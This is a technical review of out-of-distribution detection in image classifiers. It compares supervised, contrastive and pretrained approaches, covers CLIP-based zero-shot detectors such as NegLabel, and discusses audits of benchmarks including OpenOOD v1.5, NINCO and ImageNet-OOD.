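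Yang and colleagues' guarantee of failure covers only OOD inputs that differ from the training data in nothing but the label. Unlabelled detectors can still catch other OOD inputs by using other features.

### The adjacent-OOD test

Standard tests can miss label blindness because their OOD images come from a different dataset and usually differ in more than the label. Yang and colleagues therefore built a test in which known and new classes come from the same dataset. They held out a random quarter of the classes as OOD, which they call adjacent OOD, and trained on the rest. They repeated this three times.

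The experiments mainly used three datasets, which cover seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. In the faces dataset, an OOD image may show a person from the training data with a different expression, so it can resemble the training images in nearly everything except the label.

They trained a ResNet-50 with labels, SimCLR (a form of instance discrimination that takes its comparison images from the current batch), or rotation prediction. They also tested a diffusion model that fills in masked parts of an image, measuring familiarity by how well the result matches the original. The table gives AUROCs, with Mahalanobis distance measured from the centre of all the training data.

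| Training | Score | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | MSP | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 | 0.853 | 0.783 |
| SimCLR | Nearest neighbours | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.611 | 0.776 | 0.688 |
| SimCLR | Mahalanobis | 0.550 | 0.527 | 0.644 | 0.776 | 0.702 |
| Rotation | Nearest neighbours | 0.461 | 0.511 | 0.497 | 0.714 | 0.481 |
| Diffusion | Perceptual difference | 0.547 | 0.538 | 0.529 | | |

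On faces and cars, the methods without labels performed close to chance. A map of where SimCLR's features responded in the images showed little activity around the mouth and eyebrows, where expressions are most visible. SimCLR did much better on CIFAR-10, whose classes look so different that features for telling images apart also help to tell classes apart. Results on CIFAR-10 varied by about eight points between splits.

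The same SimCLR features worked very well on far-OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.997 for the network trained on faces, 0.981 for cars and 0.998 for food. A developer who tested the face detector only on CIFAR-10 would have thought it nearly perfect.

The supervised network did not solve the problem either. Its FPR@95 was between 81% and 89% on the three main datasets, compared with 95% for guessing. Most new expressions and car models would still pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

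The supervised network also used MSP while the SimCLR network used distances, so part of the difference between them could come from the scores rather than the training. Shrinking the car photographs to 64 by 64 pixels may also have made that dataset harder for every method in the table, because two versions of one car can differ in small details.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a finite random sample can always miss a class. A class that makes up 1% of images is absent from 37% of random samples of 100 images, but from only about 0.004% of samples of 1,000. More practically, they argue that nobody can sample the future, so a dataset of diseases collected today contains none that will first appear next year. Neither argument shows how closely the missing classes will resemble the known ones.

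They accept that unlabelled detectors have uses. If the aim is to find any disease, the detector can safely treat a new disease as familiar. There will be no new models of Second World War aircraft, so users of a classifier for them mostly need protection against images of other things. Detectors pretrained on captioned images are a separate case, because the captions can supply the missing label information.

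### When labels help most

Du, Sun and Li (2024) made a cleaner comparison in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, using contrastive training and the same kind of score both with and without labels. They also derived conditions under which labels should help.

Their analysis treats the altered views of all training images as points in a network of links. Without labels, the strength of the link between views $x$ and $x'$ is

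$$\zeta_{xx'} = \mathbb{E}_{\bar{x}}\big[\mathcal{T}(x \mid \bar{x})\,\mathcal{T}(x' \mid \bar{x})\big]$$

where $\mathcal{T}(x \mid \bar{x})$ is the probability that altering the original image $\bar{x}$ produces $x$. Suppose there are two photographs of cats, each with two equally likely crops. Two crops of the same photograph have a link of 0.125, and crops of different photographs have none. Labels add a link of 0.0625, times a chosen weight, between any two crops of the cats. The features that this form of contrastive training learns are the main patterns in these links, which Du and colleagues could calculate exactly.

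One paper proves a lower bound on how much in-distribution (ID) labels improve out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The benefit is greatest when the OOD inputs are closely linked to the ID inputs, and when the ID inputs have few links without labels but strong links to labelled images of other classes. In the paper's example, the training classes are two breeds of cat, Ragdoll and Sphynx. Without labels, photographs of a third breed, the Scottish Fold, may have the same features as the known breeds. Photographs of dogs may have different features even without labels, so labels help less in detecting them.

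The theorem measures detection by the error of a linear classifier fitted to the features, like the oracle in Li and colleagues' experiments. It is therefore about the information in the features, and a detector that has never seen OOD inputs may not be able to use all of that information.

The experimental results match the prediction. On CIFAR-100, labels raised AUROC by 12.3 percentage points on near-OOD images and by 6.06 points on far-OOD images. In a comparison using only the nearest-neighbour score, labels raised near-OOD AUROC from 0.820 to 0.909 with CIFAR-10 as the training data, and from 0.586 to 0.743 with CIFAR-100. Keshtmand and colleagues found the same pattern with their two contrastive losses, with a larger gain on CIFAR-100 images than on house numbers. The pattern is more credible because two groups found it using different contrastive losses.

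### Training with both objectives

In the toy case, class discrimination may miss the background and instance discrimination may miss the shape, so it makes sense to train with both. Winkens and colleagues did this with a ResNet-50 whose features feed two small networks. One produces the class logits for a supervised loss, and the other a shorter vector for a SimCLR loss. Both losses shape the shared features, which therefore have to separate the classes and keep enough detail to tell images of the same class apart.

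One experiment compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without the contrastive loss, using each of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as a separate OOD test for the Mahalanobis score. The contrastive loss improved detection across the whole range of CLP, most of all for high-CLP classes such as leopards, which resemble the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. Oranges and oak trees resemble nothing in CIFAR-10 and were easier to detect.

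This is compatible with the toy case, even though instance discrimination there helps with backgrounds and not with new classes, because the background stands for anything that the labels do not require. A supervised network may discard a leopard's spots because they do not help to separate cats from trucks, while a network that has to tell one cat from another benefits from keeping fur markings. Labels and instance discrimination can therefore each improve near-OOD detection when the other is already present.

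A benchmark index lists an AUROC of 0.929 for Winkens and colleagues' method on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Keshtmand and colleagues' best result on that pair was 0.902, but the two studies trained their networks differently, so the gap does not measure the value of combining instance and class discrimination.

Winkens and colleagues also report that their method beat outlier exposure without using any outliers. More recent benchmark results cast some doubt on this. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an average near-OOD AUROC of 0.948 for outlier exposure with CIFAR-10 as the training data, well above the methods it lists that don't use outliers. However, that figure overstates how well outlier exposure performs, because the outliers used in training come from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the two test sets. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024) leaves the method out of its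 near-OOD comparison for this reason.

A network trained with the combined objective retains information about the background, which makes a detector more likely to reject a known object in a new setting, even if the classifier labels it correctly. The CIFAR tests do not measure this kind of false alarm because all their OOD images belong to new classes.

### Which labelled loss to use

Larger comparisons do not support replacing cross-entropy with the supervised contrastive loss, although Keshtmand and colleagues found that the contrastive loss did better on CIFAR-10.

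Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 with each of four losses that use labels. Besides cross-entropy, they tested:

- **Triplet loss**, which compares an image $a$ with an image $p$ of the same class and an image $n$ of another. It equals $\max(0,\, D(a,p) - D(a,n) + 1)$, where $D$ is the squared distance between features, so it is zero once the other class is further away by a margin of 1.
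- **Prototype loss**, which learns one central point per class and pulls each image towards the point of its own class.
- **Average precision loss**, which trains the score for each class to rank images of that class above all others.

Each combination of loss and dataset was run five times. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Each table cell gives the classification accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC as percentages.

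| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.0 / 88.2 / 91.0 | 77.1 / 80.9 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 83.5 / 91.2 |
| Triplet | 93.6 / 88.9 / 92.3 | 69.0 / 77.0 / 80.5 | 68.1 / 74.4 / 84.7 |
| Prototype | 95.1 / 87.9 / 91.3 | 78.2 / 80.0 / 79.9 | 86.1 / 80.8 / 89.7 |
| Average precision | 94.9 / 88.8 / 92.3 | 77.2 / 79.3 / 77.7 | 86.7 / 82.5 / 90.5 |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent loss. It was always close to the best on CIFAR-10, and it had the best near-OOD result on both larger datasets. On near-OOD images, the triplet loss did best with ten classes and worst with 100 or 200, where its accuracy also fell sharply. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to find when there are many varied classes.

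The study did not include MoCo or the supervised contrastive loss, so it cannot settle how instance discrimination compares with class discrimination. It also paired each loss with its own score, such as the distance to the nearest training image for the triplet loss and the entropy of the class probabilities for average precision. Genç and colleagues say that their results describe these pairs. A developer has to choose such a pair anyway, but the table does not show whether the triplet features or the nearest-neighbour score caused the failure on ImageNet-200.

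CIDER is a contrastive method that uses labels and spreads the classes out over a sphere. Its results show a similar change with the number of classes. The near-OOD AUROCs below come from *RankOOD*, which compares CIDER with MSP on an ordinary classifier.

| Training data | MSP | CIDER |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.731 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 | 0.806 |

CIDER's advantage on CIFAR-10 was larger in FPR@95, which it lowered from 48% to 32%, but on CIFAR-100 it raised FPR@95 from 55% to 72%. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* reports the same CIFAR-10 averages to two decimal places, so the two papers probably took them from the same runs, and they count as one piece of evidence. The MSP figures are within a point of what Genç and colleagues got for cross-entropy in their own runs, which makes the baseline more trustworthy.

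Contrastive training with labels has its clearest advantage over cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, the dataset with the fewest classes. On CIFAR-100 with labels, Du and colleagues' nearest-neighbour result is 0.743, which is close to CIDER's and, like CIDER's, below plain MSP. These results don't support replacing cross-entropy with a contrastive loss in a classifier with a hundred or more classes. Adding a contrastive loss to cross-entropy, as Winkens and colleagues did, may still help, but for their class-by-class test they trained only on CIFAR-10, where contrastive methods have generally done best.

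## Large-scale pretraining and zero-shot detectors

Most of the networks in those comparisons learned only from the classifier's own training images. A network pretrained on millions of varied pictures may have features for foxes and bus tickets before it learns to separate cats from dogs.

### Near-OOD gains from pretrained transformers

In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fine-tuned ImageNet-21K-pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as near-OOD data. Their best transformer reached an AUROC of 0.96 with Mahalanobis distance, compared with about 0.85 for the best earlier method. They also sorted the images by eye and scored about 0.96.

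The table gives their results for several designs. BiT is a family of ResNets, and MLP-Mixer is a network without convolutions or the attention layers used in transformers.

| Network | Accuracy, % | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| BiT, larger ResNet-101 | 91.6 | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 0.953 | 0.902 |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.0 | 0.955 | 0.919 |
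| ViT-B/16, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained without labels | 89.0 | 0.888 | 0.813 |

Pretraining on a large collection was not enough by itself, since the smaller ResNet was pretrained this way and still did worse than the best earlier method. The models in the last two rows have nearly equal accuracy, so their 0.04 difference in detection performance is a fair estimate of what labels in pretraining added.

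Fort and colleagues then trained a new final layer on a few examples of the outlier classes. One image per class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten raised it to 0.995. These figures apply when the user knows which new classes to expect and can photograph them.

Later work confirmed that pretraining helps and suggested that the benefit depends less on one particular method. *In or Out?* (2023) found that pretraining on larger datasets generally helps detectors, especially those that use features, but that the type of pretraining has a strong effect. *Rethinking Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (2023) used masked image modelling, which trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images. It reports better near-OOD detection without any outlier examples than Fort and colleagues achieved with up to ten per outlier class. Scale has not removed the problem, since the oracle still had some error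 with the largest DINOv2 network.

### Classifying from class names

CLIP, the image-text model that coped well with renditions in Averly and Chao's tests, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Its training resembles instance discrimination, but it matches each picture with its caption. The result is two networks, one for images and one for text, whose output vectors are comparable. It can then act as a pet classifier without training on any pet photographs:

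1. The text network turns "a photo of a cat", "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a rabbit" into three vectors.
2. The image network turns the photograph into a vector $h$.
3. The classifier computes the cosine of the angle between $h$ and each text vector $e_c$, which serves as the logit $\ell_c$ of class $c$.
4. The class with the largest cosine is the answer.

This is zero-shot classification, and anyone can change the list of classes by typing different names. The cosines are about 0.3 for a matching picture and text and 0.1 for a mismatch. Because this difference is small, methods usually divide the cosines by a small constant $\tau$ before applying softmax.

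Softmax over the class names, as in any classifier, can give one class a high probability even when none of them fits the image. Suppose a photograph of a bus ticket has cosine similarities of 0.19 with "cat", 0.14 with "dog" and 0.13 with "rabbit". At a temperature of $\tau = 0.01$, "cat" gets a probability of 0.99.

The remedy is to add names from outside the list. Fort and colleagues tested this with names that described the OOD data. To separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, they gave CLIP the class names of both datasets and used the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names as the score, which raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.947. With house numbers as the OOD data, adding the single word "number" raised AUROC from 0.931 to 0.997.

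### Negative labels

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, removed the need to know those names. Their method, NegLabel, takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and measures how close each is to the class names according to CLIP's text network. It keeps the 10,000 most distant words as negative labels. With $K$ class names and $M$ negative labels, whose vectors are $\tilde e_j$, the score is

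$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,\, e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h,\, e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h,\, \tilde e_j)/\tau}}$$

If "ticket" is a negative label and has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the photograph, the score for the bus ticket falls to about 0.0001, ignoring the other words. The full method splits the negative labels into 100 groups, computes a score for each and averages the results, which limits how far a familiar image's score falls when one word happens to match it.

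Near-OOD inputs are harder because the selection of negative labels favours words far from the class names. Suppose an image of a fox has cosines of 0.25 with "dog", 0.24 with "cat", 0.20 with "rabbit" and 0.31 with "fox". Its score is 0.003 if "fox" is a negative label. But "fox" is close to "dog", so the selection would probably leave it out. If the best remaining word is "forest", with a cosine of 0.18, the score is 0.999.

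The next table shows FPR@95 as a percentage, with ImageNet as the ID data. SUN is a dataset of scene images. MCM (maximum concept matching) is an earlier zero-shot method that applies softmax to the class names alone.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 32.2 | 38.8 | 46.2 | 58.5 | 43.9 |
| Energy, CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 26.1 | 36.0 | 39.9 | 57.6 | 39.9 |
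| NegLabel | 1.9 | 20.5 | 35.6 | 43.6 | 25.4 |

Much of the improvement does not depend on choosing the words carefully. With 10,000 words picked at random, the average was 34.8%. Choosing distant words instead lowered it to 28.2%, and grouping them lowered it further to 25.4%. NegLabel adds only about a millisecond per image.

Jiang and colleagues explain why more words help with a simple model in which each word, used as a negative label, matches an image independently of the others. If an ID image matches 1% of the words and an OOD image 2%, then with 1,000 words they match about 10 and 20. A threshold on this count that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts about 14% of OOD images. With 10,000 words, such a threshold accepts almost no OOD images. But real words overlap in meaning, and each added word is closer to the class names than the last. FPR@95 fell from 36.1% with 1,000 words to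 25.4% with 10,000, but rose to 31.7% with 50,000.

NegLabel's score sums over all the class names, so it doesn't depend on which of them fits the image. This helps when known objects look unusual, and Jiang and colleagues found NegLabel much more stable than MCM on shifted versions of ImageNet. But summing over the classes also makes the score a poor predictor of misclassification. A cartoon of a cat that CLIP labels "dog" can score close to 1, because "cat" and "dog" are both known classes.

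Researchers have since extended the idea to object detection, where a system must also locate each object. *NegAS* (2026) uses a language model to generate negative labels for the known categories.

### Level, sharpness and rankings that do not transfer

The evidence for most of these methods comes from ImageNet. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) tested whether the method that performs best on ImageNet also performs best on other datasets. They ran seven detectors with CLIP on 17 in-distribution datasets, including birds, food, pets, satellite images, line drawings, paintings and handwritten digits. They repeated part of the study with two other image-text models, SigLIP2 and PE-Core.

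They explain the differences between detectors by two measures of the cosines:

$$\text{level} = \max_c \ell_c \qquad\qquad \text{sharpness} = \max_c \ell_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell_c$$

Level is the image's highest cosine with any name, and sharpness is how far that cosine exceeds the average across all the names. An image with cosines of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 has a level of 0.30 and a sharpness of 0.10. One with cosines of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.00 has the same sharpness but a level of 0.20.

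MCM cannot tell these two images apart, because softmax ignores any amount added to all the logits. De la Jara and colleagues also show that when the softmax temperature $T$ is large compared with the spread of the cosines, as it is in MCM,

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K} + \frac{1}{KT}\,(\text{sharpness})$$

With $T = 1$, both images have an MCM score of 0.367, and the approximation gives the same value to three decimal places. The largest logit, by contrast, is the level. Energy at this temperature mostly follows the average cosine, so it discards nearly all information about sharpness.

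The best measure to use depends on the in-distribution (ID) data. An ImageNet photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 class names much better than the rest, so sharpness (how much the best match stands out) is informative. Sharpness is less informative for satellite tiles, because even an ID tile doesn't match one name much better than the others. For a classifier of bird species, level (how closely an image matches the names) separates birds from other pictures well, because nearly any bird matches the names better than other pictures do.

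The table shows FPR@95, in per cent, for five of the seven detectors. The averages cover 16 datasets, excluding one that shared images with its OOD data. The last two rows compare each detector with the best of the seven on the same dataset. Mahalanobis distance needs unlabelled ID images, which CLIP labels provisionally.

| ID data | MCM | Largest logit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
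| ImageNet | 61 | 75 | 97 | 96 | 47 |
| Bird species | 23 | 2 | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellite images | 98 | 61 | 22 | 0 | 38 |
| CIFAR-100 | 83 | 65 | 78 | 39 | 89 |
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 24 | 33 | 0 | 70 |
| Average of 16 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 68.1 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst of 16 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 89 |
| Average gap to the best | 34 | 29 | 46 | 13 | 14 |
| Largest gap to the best | 98 | 61 | 73 | 57 | 70 |

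Choosing the best detector for each dataset with hindsight would give an average of about 22%. A user who picked NegLabel because it did best on ImageNet, then used it everywhere, would do 14 points worse on average and 70 points worse on the digits. Mahalanobis distance has the best average but is almost useless on ImageNet.

NegLabel's failures come from its vocabulary. The words it selected for other datasets overlapped by about 90% with those it selected for ImageNet. Compared with MCM, these words lowered FPR@95 by 13 points on ImageNet but raised it by 7 on CIFAR-100 and 38 on the digits. In 7 of 13 comparisons, changing the image-text model changed which of the five detectors that use only class names and image features performed best.

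Some of the worst figures need caution because many of the datasets share one pool of OOD photographs, and De la Jara and colleagues did not remove pictures of known classes from it. When the ID data are clip art, the pool may contain a photograph of a bicycle even though "bicycle" is a known class, and a detector would be right to accept it. The reversals do not depend on such cases, since they also occur on ImageNet, CIFAR and the digits, each tested with its own established OOD collection.

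De la Jara and colleagues propose combining a detector's score with a version of the level and a version of the sharpness. They convert each into a percentile among 1,000 unlabelled ID images, then take the lowest. An image with percentiles of 0.60, 0.03 and 0.50 gets 0.03, so one unusual value is enough to reject it. On five tasks, this lowered MCM's average FPR@95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. The gap between the best and worst of five detectors shrank from 30 points to 3, so the choice of detector mattered much less.

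But they developed the rule on smaller samples of those same five tasks. With SigLIP2, the combined version of MCM did worse than plain MCM on both ImageNet tasks. CLIP classified only 38% of the handwritten digits correctly, so a system with a perfect OOD detector would still accept many wrong answers on that task.

### Which scores suit which network

A fine-tuned network also needs a score that suits its features. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 20 scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch and a ViT fine-tuned from pretrained weights. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with either its 100 classes or 20 broader ones), and Tiny ImageNet.

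The study trained the VGG-13 in three ways. The first used ordinary cross-entropy and a separate output that learned to estimate confidence. The second let the network request hints about the right label in exchange for a penalty, and the third let it put part of its probability on abstaining. The OOD datasets were grouped as near, mid or far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space. A statistical test then identified the detection scores that were not significantly different from the best one.

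| Task | VGG-13 from scratch | Fine-tuned ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ID data | MSP and similar scores | MSP and similar scores |
| Near shifts | energy, largest logit | no clear winner |
| Mid shifts | angles to class means, distance to class boundaries, energy | reconstruction error |
| Far shifts | angles to class means, distance to class boundaries, nearest neighbours | parts of the features outside the main directions |

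Reconstruction error measures how badly the main directions of the training features reproduce a new feature vector. The first row is consistent with Averly and Chao's results. A user worried about both ordinary mistakes and strong shifts therefore has reason to run two scores.

The comparison cannot show that pretraining caused the difference between the columns, because the two networks also differ in design. The "near" group is probably further from the in-distribution data than CIFAR-10 is from CIFAR-100, because the OOD collections contain scenes, textures and house numbers.

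Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detection scores would work well from the features alone, using eight measures of neural collapse. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18s. The best score on the predicted shortlist closed 51% to 84% of the gap between the strongest fixed choice and the best available score. This overstates the practical benefit, because the shortlist held about four to six scores and a user without OOD data would still have to choose among them.

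### Confidence on damaged images

Newer vision-language models give written answers to questions about images. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 849 multiple-choice questions. Each question had a clean image and 95 corrupted versions of it, covering 19 types of corruption at five severities. The study measured confidence as the softmax probability of the chosen option.

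Damaging the pictures turned 23% of the right answers into wrong ones and 10% of the wrong answers into right ones. Sui and colleagues selected questions whose answers tend to change when the picture is damaged, so these rates are not estimates of everyday failure. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest accuracy on clean pictures, 67%, and also lost the most, almost 12 points.

The wrong answers often had high confidence. Sui and colleagues measured the difference between each answer's confidence and its correctness, scored as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If an answer goes from right with confidence $p$ to wrong with confidence $q$, this difference changes from $1 - p$ to $q$, an increase of $p + q - 1$. The average increase was 0.68, and since $p$ cannot exceed 1, the new wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 0.68.

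Confidence fell by an average of only 0.02 when an answer stayed right after the damage, and 0.01 when it stayed wrong. These results give less reason to expect damage to lower confidence the way it did for the ResNet-50 on corrupted ImageNet photographs. However, they do not measure how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model that chooses among written answers may also behave differently from CLIP with a list of class names.

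### What "unseen" means after pretraining

Fort and colleagues treated the CIFAR-10 classes as new, but ImageNet-21K has labelled pictures of ships, frogs and aeroplanes. Their networks had already been trained to distinguish these from many of the known classes. CLIP's training pictures came from the internet and almost certainly include foxes and bus tickets. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) calls such inputs PT-OOD, for "pre-trained OOD", and argues that they need separate tests. The 2024 survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* also describes the definition of OOD as changing with large pretrained models.

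The fox is still a semantic shift for the pet classifier. If most images in use will show common animals and objects, pretraining on them makes the detector more useful. The benchmark is a fair test in that case, because the new classes in use are as familiar to the network as those in the test. The benchmark overstates how well the detector will work for a disease or product that first appears after pretraining. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' results for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

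Earlier exposure to a new class can also make that class harder to detect, as happened with the memos in Balachandran's tests. Exposure seems to help when it teaches the network to separate the new class from the known ones, but to hurt when the detector only checks whether an input resembles past training data.

The same question applies to the words used as negative labels. WordNet contains many names of plants and animals, which probably contributes to NegLabel's 1.9% on iNaturalist. WordNet has no names for things invented after it was compiled, but an older word may match a new object closely enough for NegLabel to detect it.

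Splitting data by date can test whether a detector recognises classes that were absent from pretraining as OOD. Fort and colleagues also classified bacteria from DNA fragments, with ten classes discovered before 2011 as ID data and 60 discovered after 2016 as the OOD test. Pretraining raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.65 to 0.77. The pretraining data included unlabelled DNA from bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, but none from the test classes, so familiarity with those classes cannot explain the gain. An AUROC of 0.77 is well below the 0.96 on CIFAR, but DNA fragments may be harder, and this model's pretraining was far narrower than CLIP's. For images, a developer could compare detection of common objects left off the class list with detection of products launched after the pretraining data ended.

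## Audits of out-of-distribution benchmarks

Nearly every detection figure in the earlier sections depends on which images the researchers chose as OOD data. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared the choices in more than 100 papers and found no consistent pattern. Some papers used images with obvious artefacts, which made detection trivial. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark is meant to end this inconsistency by standardising the data, code and measures, and it reports results for about 40 methods.

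### How OpenOOD v1.5 works

| Training data (ID) | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | handwritten digits, house numbers, Textures, Places | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | the same four | the same 20 classes |
| ImageNet, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | part of OpenImage-O |

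SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, and OpenImage-O is a varied set of photographs from another large collection.

A test starts with a classifier trained on the ID images. The researchers choose the detector's settings using the tuning images and a small set of ID images. They then compute AUROC on each test set and average it within the near and far groups. Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times, except on full ImageNet, where they mostly used published networks.

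The separate tuning images matter because earlier researchers had often tuned detectors on the test images. The first version of OpenOOD had a similar flaw, because its outlier training images shared classes with the test images, so a method could learn the supposedly unseen classes during training.

For CIFAR, the near and far groups are based on image content. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found it hard to say which datasets were closest to 1,000 varied classes, so they called a dataset "near" if detectors did badly on it. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on the ImageNet benchmark because of how the groups were defined.

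The table gives near-OOD and far-OOD AUROCs, in per cent, for four post-hoc detectors. ASH sets the smaller feature values to zero before computing the energy.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 / 90.7 | 76.0 / 85.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 / 93.0 | 71.1 / 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 / 89.7 | 55.4 / 74.3 |
| ASH | 75.3 / 78.5 | 78.2 / 95.7 |

ASH was the best of the four methods on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10, and no method was best on every benchmark. The rankings of zero-shot detectors varied just as much.

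### Known objects in the OOD images

An OOD test set for new classes should contain no known classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein) checked this on 400 random images from each common OOD test set for ImageNet. An image counted as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even in the background. Unclear cases were ignored.

| Test set | Images with a known class, % |
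|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 |
| Species | 57.0 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 |
| Textures | 25.6 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5 |

Some of these errors come from overlapping class lists, such as the Places class "hayfield" and the ImageNet class "hay". Others come from what individual pictures happen to show, such as a zebra in the Textures class "striped" or a plate beside a table knife.

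Contamination on this scale limits the score any detector can achieve. If 59.5% of the Places images count as ID, a perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would have an FPR@95 of about 57% on Places. On SSB-hard, a detector that perfectly separated new classes from known ones would have an AUROC of only about 0.79, because it could do no better than chance on the 41.6% of images that show known classes. SSB-hard supplies half of OpenOOD's near-OOD average for ImageNet, so the best methods may be closer to the ceiling than their scores of around 80% suggest.

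Test images contaminated with in-distribution objects also penalise better detectors more. One test image shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer identified the oranges, an ImageNet class, with high confidence, so the benchmark counted a false acceptance. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the benchmark counted a correct rejection. When the researchers removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, FPR@95 for a vision transformer fell by 26 points with MSP and by 33 with Mahalanobis distance.

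The strict definition is debatable. If a fox fills a photograph and a cat sits far behind it, "cat" correctly labels something in the picture, but many users would still want a person to check the image. Even so, a test that penalises a detector for accepting a picture of hay labelled "hay" is wrong.

**NINCO.** Bitterwolf and his co-authors then built a clean test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), and inspected all 5,879 images by hand. Results are given separately for each of its 64 new classes, which shows differences that an average would hide. Their best combination, a pretrained vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance, accepted as in-distribution 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often call "sea lion", and 84% of the doughnuts, which are often confused with bagels. The seals can be recognised, since a network trained on the larger set of ImageNet-21K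 labels identified 92% of them as fur seals. The researchers chose many of the classes for their difficulty, so these figures do not estimate how often a deployed classifier would fail.

The audit also included 17 "unit tests" made of simple artificial images. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images in it. A pretrained ConvNeXt with Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey image. Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. These failures matter even though the images are simple, because a covered or broken camera can produce such images. A check for blank images would catch them.

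Researchers have started to use cleaner data such as NINCO, which *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists among its datasets. But OpenOOD v1.5 combines NINCO with SSB-hard and keeps Textures, so its averages still include results on contaminated images.

### New classes or a new style

Even when a test set contains no objects from the training classes, a detector may respond to the images' source or style instead of their new classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tried to remove this cue in *ImageNet-OOD* by taking new classes from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as the ImageNet training data. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who studied single-domain training.)

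They first dropped the 1,000 known classes and every category broader or narrower than one of them. They also dropped all living things, because the category tree behind ImageNet is unreliable for these. For instance, it omits that cattle are herbivores. Finally, they spent 26 hours choosing classes that a person can tell from the known ones and removing mislabelled pictures. This left 31,807 images in 637 classes.

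The table gives average AUROCs, in per cent, for 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The errors in the third column include mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last column, ImageNet-R (paintings and cartoons of known classes) counts as ID and ImageNet-OOD as OOD.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD, failure prediction | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
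| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 86.9 | 48.0 |
| Largest logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 84.1 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 83.1 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 81.0 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 65.9 | 37.8 |

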